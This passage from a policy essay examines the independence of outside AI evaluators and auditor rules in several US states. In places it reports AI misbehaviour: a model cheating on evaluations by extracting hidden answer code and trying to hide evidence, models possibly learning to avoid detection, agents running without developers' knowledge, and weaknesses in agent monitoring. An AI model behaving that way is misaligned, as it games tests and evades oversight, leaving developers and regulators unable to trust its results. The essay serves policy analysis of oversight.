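| Apollo | Could models covertly subvert their developers, and would anyone notice? | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
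| Goodfire | Monitoring training and correcting unwanted behaviour | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Of the four, Goodfire is the least like a certifier, because its main job is to help OpenAI improve its models. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. As thezvi notes, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

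The comparison with Boeing's unit members also depends on who pays the evaluators. METR's staff will work inside OpenAI without receiving a salary from it, but Anthropic will pay Faculty. Under one proposal that Reuters describes, an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time, to prevent leaks. Its staff would then depend on a single company while they worked there, as Boeing's unit members did.

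Employees can also become reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He has a grievance, but employees who believe his version may keep quiet even if it is wrong. At Boeing in 2022, more people feared retaliation than had experienced interference.

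### Three scores for one model

An evaluator who wants to please a developer may not have to falsify anything, because honest methods can give very different results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

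METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model has not done the task. Counting it as success is also defensible, because a model that finds hidden source code has shown skill and might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a capable model. METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement.

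METR's standard method gave the lowest figure, which made the model look least dangerous. METR already used that method for other models and published the other two results, so the low figure isn't evidence that it favored the developer. Issuers always wanted higher credit ratings, but an AI developer may want a low figure to make its model look safe to regulators and a high one to make it look powerful to customers. An investigator looking for bias in AI evaluations would therefore first have to work out which result the developer preferred.

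METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale for AI self-improvement. METR's own test had not settled the matter, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores may well have been accurate, but METR, like a rating analyst with a loan tape, had to trust figures from the party with the most at stake.

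METR also had to judge what the cheating implied about OpenAI's safety work. It was somewhat reassured, reasoning that a company that had noticed and reported this misbehaviour would probably notice worse. A more suspicious evaluator might have stressed that some incidents involved attempts to hide evidence. METR warned that a future model that seemed to misbehave less might only have learned to avoid detection, and that tests before release could not rule this out.

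OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the staff were checking for confidential information and that their review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

### Has an evaluator bent?

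The nearest thing to an acknowledgement comes from METR. Early in 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. Among other things, METR:

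- let any company withdraw without the public knowing;
- objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason;
- left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusions;
- avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions. By the counterfactual test, its published report was probably somewhat gentler than one from a careful evaluator with no ties to the companies. Such an evaluator might also have dropped a claim it could not defend, but it would have had less reason to accept doubtful redactions or avoid comparisons. This is a small difference in presentation, and it doesn't establish that METR's estimate of the risk was too low. The right to withdraw quietly could have done more harm, because a company that expected a bad result could have left the public with a report on only its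 rivals.

Evaluators have also published findings that developers might not have welcomed. In October 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents after testing it for three weeks. METR had reported similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March. Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did better than both earlier models and people on tests of sabotaging AI research.

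In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had given METR data on unreleased models and let it interview staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap.

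The finding looks awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that a company is advancing twice as fast. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The report is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than a finding with no commercial upside would be. METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the data, and outsiders can't do much to resolve the disagreement because most of the key evidence was deleted.

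None of these accounts identifies an evaluator that changed a conclusion to please a developer, but they don't rule it out. A certifier that sometimes favors its clients can still publish bad news, as the rating agencies did when they warned about the housing market. Economists can't compare large customers with small ones, as they did for ratings, because AI evaluations are far fewer, their methods differ, and confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence. The emails in which S&P managers worried about losing deals became public only after the ratings had failed, so the absence of similar emails from AI evaluators is not very reassuring.

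## Rules for choosing and paying AI auditors

American lawmakers have started to write rules for AI auditors, and most of these rules let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Many rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball argued for a similar arrangement, which he likened to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. This history comes from *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) that opposes letting developers pick their auditors.

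### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. In an early version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have had a new state commission set the standards. The enacted law has neither the presumption nor the commission. LawAI's essay, written before the bill passed, reports that it had failed and criticizes a liability shield that has since been removed.

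Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. This ban is one of the criteria the agency must consider when it designates an IVO, not a separate offence with its own penalty. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will help write the criteria for auditors their employers may hire.

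No developer has to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still want an audit, because the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives the audit some legal value to the developer, but much less than a high credit rating had for issuers.

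AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with California law without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and need not give it to anyone else. The report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The state can investigate complaints against an auditor and, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, remove it from the registry. IVOs must also report to the state every year, on their methods and funding rather than their findings.

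A developer in California could therefore commission three audits and show a court only the best one, much as issuers shopped for ratings. The developer would run a higher risk of exposure than issuers did, because auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for ten years, and someone suing the developer might obtain them.

Keeping these reports private also has an advantage, because a developer that wants to find its own weaknesses has little reason to press for a flattering report that nobody else will read. The pressure grows when outsiders rely on the report, which is also when the report is most useful to them.

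### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois act's most significant departure from comparable laws in California and New York.

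The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as passed by the state senate, has each large developer choose and pay its own auditor. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Payment may not depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate for such access. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and the audit provisions set no minimum time. Lack of time seriously limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

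Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may first redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state receives the same redacted version. Mandatory publication makes shopping for a favourable auditor harder than in California, because a developer cannot keep an unfavourable report to itself. Before the report arrives, however, the developer could still drop an auditor that seemed likely to write an unfavourable one.

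The audit's scope may matter more than how the auditor is chosen and paid. The law requires each developer to write and follow a safety framework, which includes the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. If a developer sets its threshold for hacking ability too high, an honest auditor can report full compliance even though the model is dangerous. Mandel's proposal to judge rating agencies by whether they followed their published methods has the same weakness.

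### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for IVOs in spring 2026. *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) later replaced it with a similar programme that takes effect on 1 October 2027. According to the legislature's analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs under the new programme, and an outside body will evaluate the results. LawAI reports that a certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

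Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. LawAI notes that under these plans, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the report | Government's power over the auditor |
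| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer | Can end its designation or registration |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer; state and public get a redacted copy | None in the audit provisions |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | A court may consider the certificate | Approves up to five |
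| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer | Typically the developer | Federal overseers | Licenses it |

The White House has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor over a harsh report without breaking the law.

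A developer that chooses its auditor each year can usually replace it. The safeguards in California and Illinois limit what kind of auditor a developer may hire, but they don't stop it from hiring a different one the following year.

### What a ban on contingent fees leaves

A developer can reward a favourable report without paying extra for it, by hiring the same auditor again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $m$ on each annual audit. Its chance of being rehired is $r_c$ after a clean report and $r_a$ after an adverse one. If it expects to write clean reports from then on, an adverse report this year costs it

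$$(r_c - r_a)\,\frac{m}{1 - r_c}$$

With a profit of $1 million and rehiring chances of 90 and 60 percent, an adverse report costs the auditor $3 million, or three years' profit, although its fee never depended on the result. (All the figures are invented, and the formula ignores interest.)

A law could reduce this cost by limiting how long an auditor may serve one developer. With a three-year limit, an adverse report costs the auditor $570,000 if issued in the first year, $300,000 in the second and nothing in the third. But Gujarat had such a limit and its auditors still reported falsely, presumably because a lenient auditor could find work at other plants. There are few frontier developers, so they would probably soon learn which auditors were strict.

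An auditor may also have other business with the developer. Accenture, whose AI business Anthropic chose as an evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could audit Anthropic under the Illinois rule only if the group did not count as a financial interest of one company "in the other party". AB 1405 is broader, since it rules out any business relationship that one would reasonably expect to impair the auditor's independence. Both rules are open to interpretation, and the auditor and developer will be the first to decide whether their relationship is allowed.

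### Disclosure and waiting periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure and cooling-off rules for AI auditors, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also addresses independence. Disclosure takes little effort, and several of the new laws require some. In Illinois, for example, the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report.

Disclosing who paid for an audit helps readers only if they can act on the information. Someone who learns that the developer paid the auditor can trust the report less, but doesn't know how much less, and will distrust honest auditors too. Investors knew that issuers paid for credit ratings, but those who had to hold AAA securities bought them anyway. Disclosing the audits that a developer commissioned but did not use would probably help more, because it would reveal when the developer had shopped for a favorable auditor.

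A cooling-off rule makes auditors wait before they take a job with a company they have audited. An early draft of AB 1405 set the wait at 12 months. The enacted law only forbids people to seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish. The law would not stop auditors from favouring a company they hope to join later, as some rating analysts did.

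The law does restrict movement from developers to audit firms. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the developer on the same subject in the previous 12 months. It also may not audit a system it helped design, which would bar it from certifying safeguards it had improved for the developer.

A reasonable objection to long waiting periods is that they could make auditors more independent but less competent, which would lead to more honest errors. Few people can assess a frontier model, many of them have worked for a developer, and some would not become auditors if it meant giving up a year of better-paid work.

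### Separating the auditor from the developer's choice

In a 2026 policy framework, Anthropic raised the possibility of paying auditors from a pooled fund or with government money. Either would end an auditor's dependence on payment from a particular developer. But if the developer still chooses the auditor, an auditor that writes an adverse report loses the work, and the same $3 million, whoever pays. Duflo and colleagues made the same point about pollution auditors.

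If a public body assigns auditors without regard to the developer's wishes, an auditor is as likely to be rehired after an adverse report as after a favorable one, so it loses nothing by issuing an adverse one. The auditor can still put in little effort, as Mandel warned about randomly assigned rating agencies, so somebody has to check its work.

Suppose skimping saves the auditor $300,000, a re-check exposes poor work half the time, and an exposed auditor loses a licence worth $10 million. A re-check then costs an auditor that did poor work $5 million on average. To deter an assigned auditor from skimping, the public body has to re-check more than 6 percent of audits. If the developer chooses the auditor, an adverse finding would also lose the auditor $3 million of future business. Skimping to avoid that finding therefore saves $3.3 million, and the public body has to re-check more than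 66 percent of audits to deter it.

These numbers depend on the invented inputs, but the difference between them explains why assignment and checking work better together. Re-checking is also more practical for AI than for credit ratings in one respect, because AI has few large developers. If ten developers each had one audit a year, re-checking two would match the 20 percent re-checked in Gujarat.

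But a re-check of an AI audit requires the same access as the audit itself, and none of the laws in the table clearly provides for it. In California, the state can obtain the information it needs to investigate a complaint about an auditor, but an auditor who skips a difficult test may never prompt a complaint. AB 1405 does bar audit firms from retaliating against employees who report misconduct, and employees are perhaps the most likely to notice a missing test.

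Public evaluators, whose salaries come from taxpayers, have no client to please. The FAA's managers show that this doesn't make them immune to pressure, and the UK AI Security Institute's difficulty in checking GPT-5.5's safeguards shows that public money does not buy access. A public evaluator would need a legal right to the model and its records, and ideally the power to delay a release. The remedies therefore repair different things:

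| Remedy | Fees | Selection | Access | Unchecked findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on contingent fees | Removes the direct reward | No change | No change | No change |
| Disclosure | Visible, not removed | Reveals shopping if unused audits count | Reveals gaps | Helps outsiders ask questions |
| Cooling-off rules | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Pooled or government funding | Ends direct payment | No change unless combined with assignment | No change | No change |
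| Assignment by a public body | Can still come from the developer | Ends the developer's choice | No change | No change |
| Public evaluators | Taxpayers pay | Government chooses | Needs a legal right | Can re-check others' work |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer pays premiums | Developer picks the insurer | Insurer can demand it | Insurer pays for some mistakes |

Cooling-off rules change nothing in the table because they deal with a separate problem, the hope of a job.

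### Would insurers judge better?

LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that was too lenient in assessing a developer's risk would have to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a lenient auditor may lose a client or a licence only if someone finds out. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that would not open its records. If the law barred uninsured developers from releasing models, this refusal would be a stronger threat than any a voluntary evaluator can make.

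Developers would still choose their insurers and would prefer a low premium. If three insurers make honest but imperfect estimates of the risk, the lowest is too low by $0.85s$ on average, the same amount by which the best of three ratings is too high. But an insurer that wins business because its estimate is too low loses money on it, so experienced insurers learn to add a margin, whereas rating agencies bore no such loss when their ratings were too high.

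Insurers can learn from claims when harms happen often, as small data breaches do. Suppose instead that a developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and that its insurer believes the chance is 1 in 2,000. At the true risk, there is a 98 percent chance that ten years will pass without a claim. The insurer could collect premiums for all ten years and have almost no evidence that it had charged too little.

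The insurer's share of the loss is limited too. A disaster of that size and likelihood costs $200 million a year on average. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $2 million a year, so the premium would reflect about 1 percent of the risk. The Illinois act counts property losses over $1 billion as catastrophic, so a $1 billion policy would barely cover the smallest of them. A higher limit would help, but no insurer can pay more than its capital and reinsurance allow, and several developers' models could fail at the same time for the same reason.

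Insurers also pay only when the developer is legally liable. If courts could not establish that a model had caused an attack, or if the law protected developers from such claims, the premium would be low no matter how dangerous the model was.

The mortgage crisis is another reason for doubt. The insurer AIG guaranteed large amounts of mortgage-related CDOs with its own capital at stake, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008. Like the banks that kept CDOs, AIG had a reason to judge the risk correctly, but it had no better forecast of house prices.

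Compulsory insurance would therefore probably improve the assessment of ordinary harms, and might lead developers to open records they now keep closed. For rare catastrophes, insurers would have better motives than paid auditors, but there is little reason to expect them to price the risk accurately without a better way to estimate it.

### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of IVOs argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition among them should produce better standards. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license the verifiers.

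As with Boeing's engineers, expertise is a reason to use private auditors but not to let developers pick them, since a public body could assign the same experts. Speed is a better reason to let developers choose, because they can hire auditors they already know, who need less time to understand their systems and clear security checks. Assigning auditors from a pre-approved list would lose some of that familiarity, though the assignment itself need not take long.

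Competition among verifiers could make audits better or worse. If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete to offer what developers want, which may be a fast and cheap audit, a thorough one, or a lenient one. Licensing is supposed to exclude lenient verifiers, so that the rest compete on price and skill. This works if the government can recognize a lenient audit before a disaster exposes it. The SEC recognized rating agencies, but their mortgage ratings were still inaccurate.

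Hadfield's version partly answers this, because the government would hold private regulators to account for safety results as well as approve their qualifications. For common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, an agency could count incidents at the companies each regulator oversees and withdraw the licences of regulators with bad records. This method would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no incidents to count.

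Connecticut's limit of five IVOs shows how hard it is to choose the right number. If a developer could get a provisional view from all five and hire the most favourable, it would gain about $1.16s$ from honest disagreement alone. If there were only one IVO, the developer could not shop around, but it would also have no alternative if that IVO were slow or incompetent. The pilot may produce some evidence, since someone other than the state department will evaluate it.

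Developers may also have reason to prefer a strict auditor, since a company that will have to pay for the harm its model does would rather learn of a flaw before release. Boeing had this reason too, but its managers did not pursue the doubts about MCAS. A developer's interest in finding flaws is probably strongest early in development, when they are easier to fix, and weakest just before release.

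### The FAA as a model

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA. The most attractive part of that model is the FAA's power to withhold a certificate. An airline can't fly passengers in an aircraft that the agency has not approved, whereas in Illinois an adverse audit does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model. Anthropic would be subject to such a regulator, which makes the proposal more credible in one way, but a costly approval process could burden its smaller competitors more.

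The FAA leaves most of the checking to others, and by the time it approved the 737 MAX, it had delegated every certification plan to Boeing. A new AI regulator would probably have even fewer experts than the FAA at first, since it would compete with developers for the same people. It would also have less time, because AI developers release new models several times a year, while the 737 MAX took about six years from Boeing's decision to build it to the FAA's approval.

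An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would have to delegate, either to developers' own testers, much like the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA, or to outside auditors. The evidence from Boeing suggests that outside auditors are safer, because they can have more than one client and the developer doesn't control their promotions. But developers' testers know the models better. If the regulator used them, it could appoint and supervise each one itself, as the FAA used to do.

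The regulator would also need to see the raw evidence, which FAA engineers lacked for MCAS. An AI regulator that received only an auditor's conclusions, or a redacted report like the kind Illinois requires, would lack it too.

Delegation is also weak when a product changes after its assessment, as MCAS did. AI developers often change their models through further training. The Illinois act requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it will decide which modifications are substantial. A regulator modelled on the FAA would do better to make that decision itself, or at least to learn of every change the developer judged too small to report.
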